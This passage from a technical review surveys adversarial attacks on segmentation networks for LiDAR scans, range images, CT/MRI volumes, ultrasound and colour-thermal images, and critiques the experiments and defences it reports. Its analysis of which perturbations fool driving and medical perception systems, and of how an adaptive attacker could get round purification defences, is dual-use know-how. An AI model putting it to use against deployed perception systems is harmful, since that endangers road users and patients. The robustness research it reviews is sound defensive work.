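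A maximum-norm budget on a range image is also a poor measure of how much the scene has changed. In the tests by Bouras and colleagues, FGSM and SegPGD both changed individual cells by up to about 0.12, but the Chamfer distance was 2.39 for FGSM and 0.77 for SegPGD. Both attacks used scans from a generative model, though this does not affect the comparison between the two distances.

### Beams, surfaces and hidden objects

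An attacker who can edit the stored file can put a point anywhere, but a scanner records points only where its beams meet a surface. *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes VP-LiDAR, a framework for testing attacks. To stay within this limit, VP-LiDAR moves each point only along its own beam, by adding an offset to the distance and then converting the result back to x, y and z.

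An attacker who changes a real object has even less freedom, because denting its surface moves every point whose beam lands on the dent. Cao and colleagues therefore optimise the shape of the object and use a simulated scanner to calculate where the beams meet it.

The scan also contains few points to work with. On the example grid, a pedestrian 50 cm wide and 1.7 metres tall, standing 20 metres away, covers about 8 columns. With 64 rows over 28 degrees, the rows are about 15 cm apart at that distance, so the pedestrian covers 11 of them. That makes roughly 90 points, each with one distance to change.

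Nearer objects hide farther ones. If someone places a board between the scanner and the pedestrian, the beams that hit the board measure the distance to it, and the pedestrian's points behind it disappear. Adding a point in front of a surface therefore normally means deleting another on the same beam. An exception is when one pulse produces several echoes, which can happen when only part of it hits an object's edge. The Waymo Open Dataset, another collection of driving scans, keeps the first two returns of each pulse.

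Networks do not necessarily learn these rules. Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI scans and moved each set to between 5 and 8 metres in front of the scanner, with nothing in between. An unobstructed car at that distance would return about 2,000 points. Three detectors of different designs still found a car every time, even in a set of only 38 points, and in 99.5% of cases their confidence changed by less than 10%.

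The limits on beams and hidden surfaces therefore constrain attackers who work through the scanner, but they do not stop a network from accepting an impossible scan. A defender can use the same limits to check a scan for impossible points. The experiment tested detectors, and a segmentation network might respond differently.

Surface colour affects the scan least. Cao and colleagues note that texture hardly affects the time of flight. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models* that even a realistic physical attack on the camera image "does nothing" to a LiDAR. To attack both sensors with one object, they optimised its shape for the LiDAR and its texture for the camera.

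Paint can change how much laser light a surface reflects, which alters the recorded intensity. Zhang, Hou and Yuan add that scanners have trouble with dark colours and some materials, so points on them can go missing. But the laser works in the near infrared, where colours that a camera records as different may reflect equally well. There is therefore no reason to expect a pattern computed from red, green and blue values to produce a useful pattern of intensities or missing points.

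### Claims that go too far

These obstacles prevent a perturbation computed for an image from being applied directly to a laser scan, but an attacker can still adapt the method by choosing new variables, a new limit and, where necessary, a substitute gradient. Several papers obscure this distinction by calling image attacks unusable on 3D data and then using modified versions of them.

Xiang and colleagues adapt Carlini and Wagner's image attack to point clouds, minimising an attack loss plus the size of the perturbation. When they move existing points, they can still measure the perturbation with an ordinary norm, since each moved point has a known original. Adding points required new distance measures and a new way to start the search, so their description of existing image algorithms as "unsuitable" for point clouds holds in that case.

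Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack*, write that the irregular structure of point clouds made image attacks "ineffective" on them. They then extend FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to networks that follow an object through successive scans. They say the main difficulty was designing a suitable loss for each tracker, which comes from the tracking task rather than from the irregularity of the data.

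*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) calls the direct application of 2D attacks "not feasible" because 3D data has no order. This is partly true if "direct application" is taken literally, since code written for a pixel grid will not run on a list of points. But other obstacles matter more than the missing order, and the survey also describes 3D attacks built on image attacks.

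Cao and colleagues make a better-founded claim, that two obstacles "invalidate" earlier image-based approaches: surface texture barely affects a scan, and some processing steps have no gradients. The first obstacle does rule out using painted patterns to change measured distances. The second was an engineering problem, which they solved with the soft count.

In 2019, *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* reported that many image methods also worked on point clouds, although point cloud classifiers were easier to defend than image classifiers. In October 2026, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues put such attacks into a common testing tool in *LiDAR-SHIELD*. For segmentation, the tool runs PGD on range images, along with Square Attack, a black-box image method that changes random square regions. For detectors that take point clouds, it moves, deletes or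 adds points instead.

An attacker could still try to transfer a camera perturbation to a range image by converting it to greyscale, resizing it to 64 × 2048 and adding it to the distances. The result would be valid input, but the perturbation would be fitted to another network's response to colour, so it would probably act much like random noise. The most likely exception is a network such as RangeSAM, which adapts an image network to range images, because perturbations transferred best between image networks that shared a backbone.

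## Digital attacks on point clouds and range images

Since 2021, researchers have adapted gradient attacks to networks that segment point clouds and range images, and have caused large errors in most of the networks they tried. All of these tests changed the numbers in a stored scan, and most of the altered scans could not have come from a real sensor. The tests show that the attack methods work beyond camera images, but they are a poor guide to the networks' robustness because several of the attacks missed stronger perturbations they could have found.

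### Coloured point clouds

*On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks on three networks. PointNet++ extends PointNet by grouping nearby points, ResGCN-28 connects each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and RandLA-Net thins out very large clouds by random sampling. Most of the tests used S3DIS, a set of indoor scans with 13 classes such as wall, chair and bookcase. Each point has a colour as well as coordinates.

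The attacks had two goals, performance degradation and object hiding. Performance degradation is an untargeted attack on every point. Object hiding is a targeted attack that makes the network give one object's points a different label, such as labeling a bookcase as wall.

Each attack came in a bounded and an unbounded version. The bounded one is PGD with up to 50 steps. Instead of cross-entropy, it uses the gap between a point's correct score and its highest other score, and counts the gap as zero once the label is wrong. Mislabelled points therefore stop contributing, as in DAG. The unbounded version adapts Carlini and Wagner's image attack. It has no budget and takes up to 1,000 steps to minimise

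D + λ₁ · L + λ₂ · S

where D is the size of the perturbation, L is the sum of the gaps, and S is a smoothness penalty that adds up the distances between each point and its ten nearest neighbours. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

The table shows the average accuracy on S3DIS when the attacker changed only colours. The random noise had the same size as the unbounded perturbation.

| Network | Random noise | Bounded attack | Unbounded attack |
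|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 77.3 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| ResGCN-28 | 82.4 | 42.2 | 6.8 |
| RandLA-Net | 78.0 | 59.6 | 7.5 |

Random noise lowered the networks' scores by 3.5 to 6.2 points, so the attack's damage comes from the pattern of the changes rather than their size. For ResGCN-28, the reported size corresponds to a typical change of 5 or 10 steps out of 255 per colour value, depending on whether the paper squares its distance measure. This is close to the limits used in attacks on photographs.

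Xu and colleagues conclude that the three networks are similarly vulnerable to the unbounded attack. Their scores are similar partly because the attack was set to stop once accuracy fell below 7.6%, about what random guessing would achieve with 13 classes. Reaching that level took perturbations about four times as large on PointNet++ as on ResGCN-28. The bounded attack was also far from the worst case. It left ResGCN-28 with 42.2% accuracy, while the unbounded attack left it with 6.8% using a smaller average perturbation, although the unbounded attack had the advantage that it could concentrate its changes on a few values.

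The attack also worked on Semantic3D, whose outdoor scans contain more than 100 million points each. Only RandLA-Net could handle clouds of that size. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 16.0% under the attack, compared with 79.3% under random noise of the same size. In the object-hiding test, the network labeled 94% of the attacked car points as high vegetation.

### Colour against position

Xu and colleagues tested whether colours or coordinates are more vulnerable by letting the attacker change either or both, and counting how many of the 4,096 points the attack had to alter. These are the averages for ResGCN-28.

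| Attacker may change | Points altered, bounded | Accuracy left, bounded | Points altered, unbounded | Accuracy left, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,130 | 12.1 | 1,635 | 9.0 |
| Coordinates | 2,994 | 16.5 | 4,065 | 27.6 |
| Both | 2,407 | 31.1 | 2,519 | 12.6 |

Changing the colours of points did more damage than moving them, and altered fewer points. According to the paper, this is because ResGCN-28 gathers information from each point's nearest neighbours, which change when points move but not when their colours change. After a coordinate attack, more than 88% of the neighbours were different.

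This explanation applies to the attack as much as to the network. A gradient computed with a point's old neighbours becomes unreliable once those neighbours change, just as it does when a point crosses into another voxel. The last row of the table supports this explanation. The bounded attack on both colour and coordinates left 31.1% accuracy, compared with 12.1% for colour alone. An attacker who may change both can always leave the coordinates alone, so the best attack on both is at least as strong as the best attack on colour. The bounded attack on both therefore failed to find stronger perturbations that were available, and the attack on coordinates probably failed in the same way. Counting altered points also ignores how far each one moved, so a shift of a millimetre counts as much as a shift of a metre.

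In object-hiding attacks with unbounded colour changes, all three networks labelled more than 90% of the points on windows, doors, bookcases and boards as wall. PointNet++ did so for only 38% of the points on tables and 18% of those on chairs. Xu and colleagues suspect that complex shapes are harder to relabel. A simpler possible explanation is that a board and the wall behind it are both flat and upright, so they differ mainly in colour, whereas a chair keeps its shape whatever its colour.

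*Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* (2025) later reached the same conclusion about colour with a different method. It adapts the Critical Traversal Attack, which Tan and Kotthaus (2021) designed in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* for networks that give a whole object one label. The original attack uses explanation methods to find the points that matter most to the prediction, and changes those. The segmentation version picks one class and lowers its probability at all the points the network had assigned to it. It sets the gradient to zero except for the chosen input, such as colour, at the critical points.

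*Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* reports that changing the colours of very few points was enough for a successful attack, while attacks on spatial features required considerably larger changes for most of the networks. The networks tended to be most sensitive to green and least to red. The perturbations transferred only moderately or poorly to other architectures.

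These findings matter little for an ordinary car-mounted scanner, because it records no colour. Scans in SemanticKITTI, the standard driving dataset for LiDAR segmentation, contain coordinates and intensity, so a network trained on them has no colour input to attack. In the coloured datasets, the colours come from cameras. Xu and colleagues point out that some driving companies combine cameras with LiDAR. A colour attack on such a system is largely an attack on the camera data, which reaches the network through the point cloud. The attacker would have to alter the camera images so that each point received the right colour, which neither study tried.

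Intensity is the property of an ordinary scan most like colour, since it also belongs to a point without affecting its position. Semantic3D includes intensity, but Xu and colleagues did not perturb it because colour carries more information, so how easily an attacker could exploit it is still unknown.

### Moving, adding and deleting points in driving scans

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023) attacked only the geometry of 500 scans from SemanticKITTI and compared six networks. PointNet and PointNet++ process raw points. MinkUNet, PolarNet and Cylinder3D sort the points into cells, which in Cylinder3D are arranged in a cylinder around the scanner. SPVCNN combines cells and raw points.

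They tried three kinds of attack:

- **Moving points.** FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum, shift each coordinate by up to ε. The two iterative attacks also subtract a penalty for distance from the loss, to keep the shifts small.
- **Adding points.** The attack copies the points with the largest gradients and moves the copies with PGD.
- **Deleting points.** Over ten rounds, the attack removes the points with the largest gradients.

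The next table shows what percentage of its clean mIoU each network kept when PGD moved the points. The last column shows each network's lowest score under perturbations computed on the other five networks. Mahima and colleagues give ε without a unit, but SemanticKITTI stores coordinates in metres, so 0.09 presumably means 9 cm.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.09 | ε = 0.09, transferred |
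|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.2 | 70.2 | 60.0 | 92.0 |
| PointNet++ | 94.8 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 92.4 |
| MinkUNet | 96.8 | 54.8 | 39.8 | 25.1 |
| PolarNet | 99.4 | 60.3 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| SPVCNN | 97.4 | 65.2 | 44.0 | 25.4 |
| Cylinder3D | 85.1 | 51.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 |

Cylinder3D's score fell the most under direct attack, and Mahima and colleagues call it the most vulnerable network overall. It also had the lowest average score under MI-FGSM, but PolarNet's was slightly lower under FGSM. The FGSM results are hard to interpret because, after early samples looked too conspicuous, they allowed that attack to increase coordinates but not decrease them.

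The last column casts doubt on the ranking. A perturbation computed on PointNet left MinkUNet with 25.1% of its score, while one computed with MinkUNet's own gradients left 39.8%. SPVCNN shows the same pattern. Full access to a network should never make the best attack weaker, so PGD fell well short of the strongest possible attack on these networks. MinkUNet might be as vulnerable as Cylinder3D under a better attack.

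One possible reason is a misleading gradient, since all the networks that use cells have the same trouble with points that cross a cell boundary. Another is that shifts this large do harm whatever their pattern. Moving all three coordinates by 9 cm moves a point by almost 16 cm. A test with random shifts of the same size would have separated the two explanations, but Mahima and colleagues did not report one.

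They attribute the resistance of PointNet and PointNet++ to preprocessing that normalises the coordinates, which shrinks the shifts. However, normalising shrinks the scene by the same factor, so a 9 cm shift stays the same size relative to a kerb. A network may resist small shifts because it ignores fine geometry, which would also make it less accurate on clean scans. Because each score is a percentage of the network's own clean score, a network that labels few points correctly even on clean scans can look robust.

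Moving points harmed the segmentation of road, pavement and terrain most. Height is one of the main differences between a road and the pavement beside it, and a kerb is often only 10 to 15 cm high, so shifts of up to 9 cm can remove much of that difference.

Deleting 9% of the points lowered the networks to between 61% and 80% of their clean scores. Most of this loss comes from the scoring, which counts every deleted point as an error. When Mahima and colleagues scored only the remaining points, four of the six networks kept nearly their full score, so deletion hardly affected how they labeled those points. Adding points did affect the labels of the original ones. With 9% extra points and shifts of up to 0.9, PointNet kept 40% of its score and MinkUNet 92%.

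Mahima and colleagues describe these attacks as "not physically realizable". A point moved sideways no longer lies on the beam that measured it, and a copy placed near its original puts two measurements on almost the same beam. Deleting points is the most plausible of the three attacks, because real scanners miss some echoes, but no scanner fault would remove specifically the points with the largest gradients.

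### Comparing centimetres with colour steps

The same paper states that LiDAR networks need larger changes than image networks before their predictions change, because LiDAR networks learn geometry while image networks rely mainly on texture. This claim appears in the review of earlier work, which cites a survey and a book, and the experiments do not test it. Testing it would require a way to compare the size of changes across sensors, such as a 9 cm change in the LiDAR data and an 8/255 change in pixel values.

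A perturbation budget can be judged large or small only relative to a reference, and different references give opposite answers. The number alone is not enough, because it depends on the units. If an engineer stores the coordinates in centimetres instead of metres and divides the network's first-layer weights by 100, the network gives exactly the same output, but a budget of 0.09 becomes 9.

One way to compare the two perturbations is as a fraction of each sensor's full range. A change of 8/255 is 3% of the colour range, while 9 cm is 0.09% of a 100-metre range. By this measure, the scan changes about 35 times less than the photograph, which makes LiDAR networks look extremely fragile.

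One can just as reasonably compare each change with the difference the network has to detect. A 9 cm shift is three quarters of the height of a 12 cm kerb between pavement and road. If the two surfaces differ by 40 brightness steps in a photograph, a change of 8 steps is a fifth of that difference. By this measure, the change to the scan is larger and the claim looks right.

Image budgets are usually justified by visibility, which doesn't help with LiDAR because people rarely inspect raw scans. Coloured point clouds allow attacks on coordinates and colours to be compared within one network, and both Xu and colleagues and the 2025 study of the Critical Traversal Attack found coordinates harder to exploit than colours. That result fits the claim, but it still compares changes in distance with changes in colour, and poor gradients may have weakened the attack on coordinates.

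To compare attacks without comparing units, one could measure how much more damage each attack does than random noise of the same size on the same network. The difference is very large for photographs and point colours. The claim that fooling LiDAR networks takes larger changes is unproven without the same comparison for moved points in driving scans.

### A blur on RangeNet++

Mahima and colleagues did not test networks that take range images, but other groups have. In *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++* (2022), Zhou, Lei and colleagues attacked a widely used network of this type without using gradients. They moved each cell's value a fraction α of the way to the average of its eight neighbours, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, every cell takes the average of its neighbours.

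This blurs the range image, changing range values most at the edges of objects. Suppose a cell on the outline of a pedestrian has a range of 20 metres, as do five of its eight neighbours, while the other three fall on a wall at 30 metres. With α = 1, the cell takes its neighbours' average range of 23.75 metres, which puts the point in empty space behind the pedestrian.

With α chosen at random for each scan, the mIoU of RangeNet++ on SemanticKITTI fell from 40.7% to 27.0%. Zhou and colleagues then added a description of the local surface shape to the input, which raised the mIoU to 31.7%. When they also trained the network on blurred scans, its mIoU was 40.1% on blurred scans and 40.5% on clean ones.

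That near-perfect recovery shows that a network can learn to cope with a blur it has seen in training. It does not show whether a network can learn to resist perturbations fitted to its gradients, and adversarial training on images has never resisted those so completely. A real scanner can record a point between two surfaces when a single pulse hits both, but it would not do so along every edge in the scene.

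### PGD on range images and purification

In August 2025 tests, Gkillas and colleagues attacked LENet, a small network with 4 million parameters. On SemanticPOSS, a set of scans from a university campus, moving the 3D points before projection lowered IoU from 52.7% to 44.4%, and PGD on the range image lowered it to 36.5%.

The attack lowered the IoU from 79% to 42% for cars and from 42% to 2% for rubbish bins, but only from 77% to 67% for people.

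The main purpose of the paper is a defence called DU-AP, which cleans the range image before LENet processes it. Given an attacked image Yₙ, it looks for the image Y that minimises

½ ‖Yₙ − Y‖² + λ · R(Y) + μ · ‖∇ₕ Y‖²

The first term keeps the result close to the input. R is a learned measure of how much the result differs from a normal range image, and the last term penalises jumps between horizontal neighbours. DU-AP runs five rounds, each with a gradient step and a pass through a small denoising network, instead of solving this problem from scratch for each scan. It has only 50,000 parameters.

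The table compares DU-AP with two other defences, retraining and ATOP, on SemanticKITTI. Retraining follows the approach of Zhou and colleagues for RangeNet++, and ATOP uses a generative network with 5 million parameters. Scores are IoU in percent, and the clean score is 64.7%.

| Defence | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Retraining | 56.4 | 55.7 | 53.1 |
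| ATOP | 58.7 | 57.4 | 56.1 |
| DU-AP | 60.9 | 59.3 | 57.5 |

DU-AP recovered 69% to 74% of the lost IoU here. On SemanticPOSS it recovered 57% to 59%, slightly below the 60% minimum that Gkillas and colleagues report for all their tests.

None of these figures covers an attacker who knows about the purification, and DU-AP has not yet been tested against one. DU-AP consists of ordinary differentiable layers, so such an attacker could run PGD with gradients computed through the purifier and LENet together. JPEG compression of photographs failed a test of this kind.

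Gkillas and colleagues also installed the system on a car with a 16-beam scanner and recorded a 20-minute drive through a city. They had no human labels for this route, so they used LENet's own output on the clean scans as the correct answer, which makes the clean score 100% by definition. The attack reduced the score to 43.7% at ε = 1, and DU-AP raised it to 54.1%, recovering less than a fifth of the loss. At ε = 3, DU-AP recovered about a ninth. The defence thus worked much less well on a scanner and streets that were new to the network, a result that is easy to miss in the paper's comparison with the other defences.

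Software added these perturbations to the recorded scans, so the tests with the car measured the defence's speed and did not involve an attack through the sensor. If the attacker recomputes any x, y and z values, a range image with altered distances still has the form of a valid scan, because each point stays on its beam. But to produce that scan on a street, an attacker would have to separately control the distance measured by each of thousands of beams.

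### Generated scans

Bouras and colleagues dropped the budget altogether in July 2026. Their attack does not alter a recorded scan. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic range image in many small steps, guided by a label map that specifies where the road, cars and buildings should be. The first half of the 50 steps runs normally and establishes the scene. After each later step, the attack nudges the model's internal representation z in the direction that raises the loss of a segmentation network:

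z ← z + s · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of that loss and s sets the strength. The gradients came from a network called CENet, and RangeNet++ served to test transfer.

The table gives the relative loss of mIoU and a realism score, where a lower score means a closer statistical resemblance to real scans. The generated scans scored 106.9 without an attack.

| Attack | Loss on CENet | Loss on RangeNet++ | Realism score |
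|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.120 | 63.2% | 77.5% | 207.5 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues argue that their diffusion attack transfers better than SegPGD at a similar level of realism, but they base this on the SegPGD run at ε = 0.004. At ε = 0.016, SegPGD beat both diffusion runs in the table on all three measures, so the results do not support a general advantage. The ε values are also only nominal, since the largest measured change in each of these SegPGD runs was about 0.03.

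The percentage losses are relative to very low starting scores. Without any attack, CENet reached 9.2% mIoU on the generated scans and RangeNet++ reached 18.9%. Bouras and colleagues explain that both networks were trained on real scans and do worse on generated ones. A loss of 46.8% on CENet therefore means a fall from about 9% to about 5% mIoU.

A deeper problem is that some counted errors may not be real errors. An ordinary attack barely changes the scene, so the original labels remain correct. Here the attack may reshape the scene, and it changed some cells by almost the full range of values. If the changes turn a car into a shapeless lump, a network that no longer labels it as a car has not made a mistake, but the test counts one. People would have to check whether the altered scans still match their label maps.

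In one targeted example, the attack tried to make CENet label road as pavement. Of the cells that CENet had labelled road, 36% changed to pavement and 51% stayed road. The attack's images look smoother than those from FGSM and statistically resemble real scans. But they show streets that do not exist, so an attacker would have to build such a street for a real sensor to record the scan.

### LiDAR-SHIELD

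LiDAR-SHIELD, the October 2026 testing tool by Gkillas and colleagues, leaves the network in its own software environment and communicates with it through separate requests for basic information, predictions and gradients. Testing a new network requires only a short piece of connecting code.

Its PGD attack on range images can use either the maximum norm or the Euclidean norm. The next table gives LENet's mIoU under PGD and the black-box Square Attack, both with the maximum norm.

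| Attack | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 52.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 38.3 | 29.1 |
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.3 | 19.5 | – |

Square Attack, which uses less information about the network, did far more damage than PGD at the same budget, and more than PGD at a larger one. PGD is clearly not an upper bound on the risk here, although Gkillas and colleagues present white-box attacks as one. Its settings may partly explain the weak result. PGD takes 40 steps of size ε/40 from the clean scan, so a value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. The tool also lacks the losses that made PGD stronger on photographs, such as the one in SegPGD.

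LiDAR-SHIELD's Euclidean-norm results for LENet match those in the 2025 purification paper, so they are not a second confirmation. The earlier paper defines the budget as a limit of 3, 6 or 9 on the change in each cell, while LiDAR-SHIELD applies the same numbers to the length of the whole perturbation. The second definition is more plausible. If each cell could change by 9, PGD could use any perturbation allowed under the per-cell limit of 0.5 and should have done at least as much damage, yet LENet scored 41.7% at 9 and 34.7% at 0.5. Spread evenly over a grid of 64 × 1024 cells, a perturbation of length 9 changes each cell by only 0.035.

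Two other range-image networks responded much like LENet. With a Euclidean budget of 6, CENet fell from 61.7% to 44.3% and FIDNet from 60.8% to 44.1%. Neither paper states a unit for its segmentation budgets, so it is unclear whether 0.5 means half a metre. Developers often standardise the inputs to such networks, and one unit can then stand for many metres. The detection half of LiDAR-SHIELD gives its budgets in centimetres and metres, which makes those results easier to judge.

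Gkillas and colleagues intend the tool for testing networks before deployment. Its segmentation attacks change the network's input directly, with no check on whether a scanner could have measured the altered input.

### Methods that carried over from images

PGD, SegPGD, Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack all caused large errors when researchers ran them on 3D data. This shows that pixel-level attacks can be adapted to 3D data, at least by an attacker who can edit the scan. The conclusion holds even if the attacks tested were weak, because a stronger attack could only lower the scores further. However, weak attacks make it hard to rank the networks or compare LiDAR with cameras, since a high score may only mean that the attack was poor.

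The experiments provide no evidence of transfer from cameras, because they computed all their perturbations on 3D data and never tested one from a photograph on a scan. Xu and colleagues had to convert values even to transfer perturbations between two networks that process the same coloured point clouds, because PointNet++ and ResGCN-28 scale their inputs differently. After that conversion, perturbations computed on ResGCN-28 left PointNet++ with 39% accuracy.

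## Tests on medical volumes, thermal, depth and radar data

Raw laser scans are three-dimensional, record distance instead of colour and have no fixed grid. Data from other sensors helps separate the effects of these features. CT and MRI volumes are three-dimensional but lie on a grid, depth cameras record distance on a grid, and thermal cameras record heat on one. Researchers who have attacked segmentation networks on such grids needed to make few changes to the image methods. The lack of a grid therefore explains the difficulty with raw laser points better than the third dimension does.

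### PGD on CT and MRI volumes

A CT or MRI volume is a stack of slices in which every voxel holds a measured value. A cube 96 voxels on each side has 884,736 values, about half as many as a 1024 × 512 colour photograph. An attack changes the voxels' values but not their positions. The volume therefore meets the requirements that make PGD easy on photographs, and the attacker can use the same formula on an array with one more dimension.

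Medical studies usually measure overlap with the Dice score:

Dice = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

If an organ fills 1,000 voxels and the network marks 900, of which 800 are correct, the Dice score is 1,600/1,900, or 84%. The IoU for the same output is 800/1,100, or 73%. Dice is never lower than IoU, so the two are not directly comparable.

In *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023), Hanif, Naseer and colleagues attacked UNETR, a transformer network, on abdominal scans from the Synapse dataset. Twenty steps of PGD lowered the average Dice score from 74.3% to 62.7% at a budget of 4/255 and to 50.8% at 8/255. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 8 intensity steps, the score was still 73.9%, so the pattern of the perturbation matters here as it does in photographs.

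A year later, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, tested six networks on four datasets. BTCV and AbdomenCT-1k contain abdominal CT scans, ACDC contains MRI scans of the heart, and Hecktor contains CT and PET scans of head and neck tumours. The table gives the Dice score averaged over the six networks, calculated from the reported drops. PGD ran for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255.

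| Dataset | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 77.1 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 20.9 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 77.9 | 76.6 | 30.0 | 19.2 |
| ACDC | 84.1 | 82.9 | 22.6 | 51.2 |
| Hecktor | 73.0 | 70.7 | 34.1 | 46.4 |

All six networks scored between 33% and 35% on Hecktor under PGD, which is probably worse than it looks. If the average includes the background, as it does in the study by Hanif and colleagues, a network that finds the background perfectly and misses both kinds of tumour would score 33%.

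CosPGD, which clearly beat plain PGD on photographs, brought no advantage on these volumes, probably because the attacks lowered a smooth version of the Dice score instead of raising cross-entropy. In the standard smooth version, the gradient for a voxel of a given organ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor approaches zero when a voxel is already clearly wrong, so such voxels barely affect the attack even without extra weighting.

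Malik and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than the other designs. The PGD results on the abdominal scans in BTCV support this, since UNETR kept 48% and the convolutional SegResNet kept 20%. But on Hecktor and ACDC, the networks' scores after the attack were within five points of each other, and UNETR's smaller losses mostly reflect its lower clean scores.

### Compression as an attack

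VAFA, the attack in the last column of the table, comes from Hanif and colleagues. It works much like JPEG compression in three dimensions:

1. Divide the volume into small cubes.
2. Convert each cube into frequency components with a discrete cosine transform.
3. Divide each component by a number from a table, round the result, and multiply it by the same number again. Larger numbers in the table erase more detail.
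4. Convert the cubes back into voxels, and adjust the tables by gradient steps so that the segmentation gets worse while the volume still looks similar.

Attacking each slice separately reduced UNETR's Dice score to 61.7%, compared with 52.5% for the full 3D attack. Hanif and colleagues suggest that the network relies on neighbouring slices and that an attack on single slices does not exploit this.

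Adversarial training with PGD left UNETR vulnerable to VAFA. It scored 65.5% under PGD but 42.5% under VAFA. When trained on VAFA examples instead, it scored 64.8% under PGD and 66.3% under VAFA.

VAFA also transferred between networks much better than PGD. On BTCV, PGD perturbations computed on one network lowered the Dice scores of the other five by an average of 1.3 to 4.4 points, depending on the source network, while VAFA lowered them by 32 to 48 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the damage to low-frequency changes. But VAFA deletes information, so part of the damage may come simply from the missing detail, whether or not anyone optimised the deletion against the network. Compressing the volumes with random tables of similar strength would show how much the optimisation adds.

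*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (February 2026) tested a perturbation designed for ultrasound. It amplifies speckle, the grain that interfering echoes leave in the image. The average Dice score for thyroid nodules fell from 76% to 47%, but the drop ranged from 4 to 78 points between clips. The attack still edits two-dimensional images after they are recorded.

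### Whether a thermal image protects the labels

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so a pedestrian stands out at night. Networks that use both a colour and a thermal image often process each in its own branch and then merge the features.

Adding a second channel does not guarantee protection. Suppose a network adds the scores from its colour and thermal branches. For a pedestrian pixel, the colour branch scores person 0.6 higher than road, and the thermal branch scores it 0.4 higher. A perturbation of the colour image that lowers the colour branch's margin by 1.5 changes the total margin from 1 to −0.5, so the network labels the pixel as road even though the thermal branch still scores person higher. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports such failures in tasks other than segmentation and proposes training a network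 to detect which source disagrees with the rest. With only two channels, a disagreement alone is not enough to identify which one the attacker changed.

*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect on MFNet, a colour-thermal segmentation network. The data were 1,569 pairs of street images, about half taken at night. The table gives mIoU in percent, with budgets on the 0–255 scale. The clean score, calculated from the reported ratios, is about 37.7%.

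| Attacked channel | FGSM, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 20 | PGD, ε = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 15.8 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Thermal | 20.6 | 20.8 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Both | 12.7 | 13.2 | 10.4 | 10.3 |

At a budget of 10, PGD on the colour image alone reduced the score to 19.9%, while PGD on both images reduced it to 13.2%. Leaving the thermal image unattacked therefore prevented about seven points of the 24-point loss. At a budget of 40, it prevented half a point. With nine classes, labelling every pixel as background would score up to 11%, so at that budget the network was missing nearly every object.

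Even the seven points may be an overestimate, because FGSM on the colour image did more damage than PGD at the same budget, which shows that PGD had missed stronger perturbations. The budgets are also large enough for the changes to be visible in a photograph.

The colour attack left the thermal image unchanged, and the damage arose where the network merged the colour and thermal features. Yu and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each channel and did not add the colour perturbation to the thermal image. Their results therefore show that PGD can be adapted to thermal data, but not whether a perturbation computed for colour images also works on thermal ones.

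### Merging the images first

In *PAIF*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used a different design, in which one network blends the two images into one and a second network segments the result. They attacked both inputs at once, with gradients computed through both networks, on the same street-scene dataset. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
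| Ordinary | 56.5 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| Standard adversarial training | 50.7 | 32.8 | 26.7 |
| PAIF's adversarial training | 51.8 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

PAIF first trains the blending network on weak, medium and strong perturbations made on another network, then continues with standard adversarial training. Against perturbations of size 4/255, it raised the IoU for people from 17% to 56%, but for bumps in the road only from 0.6% to 4%.

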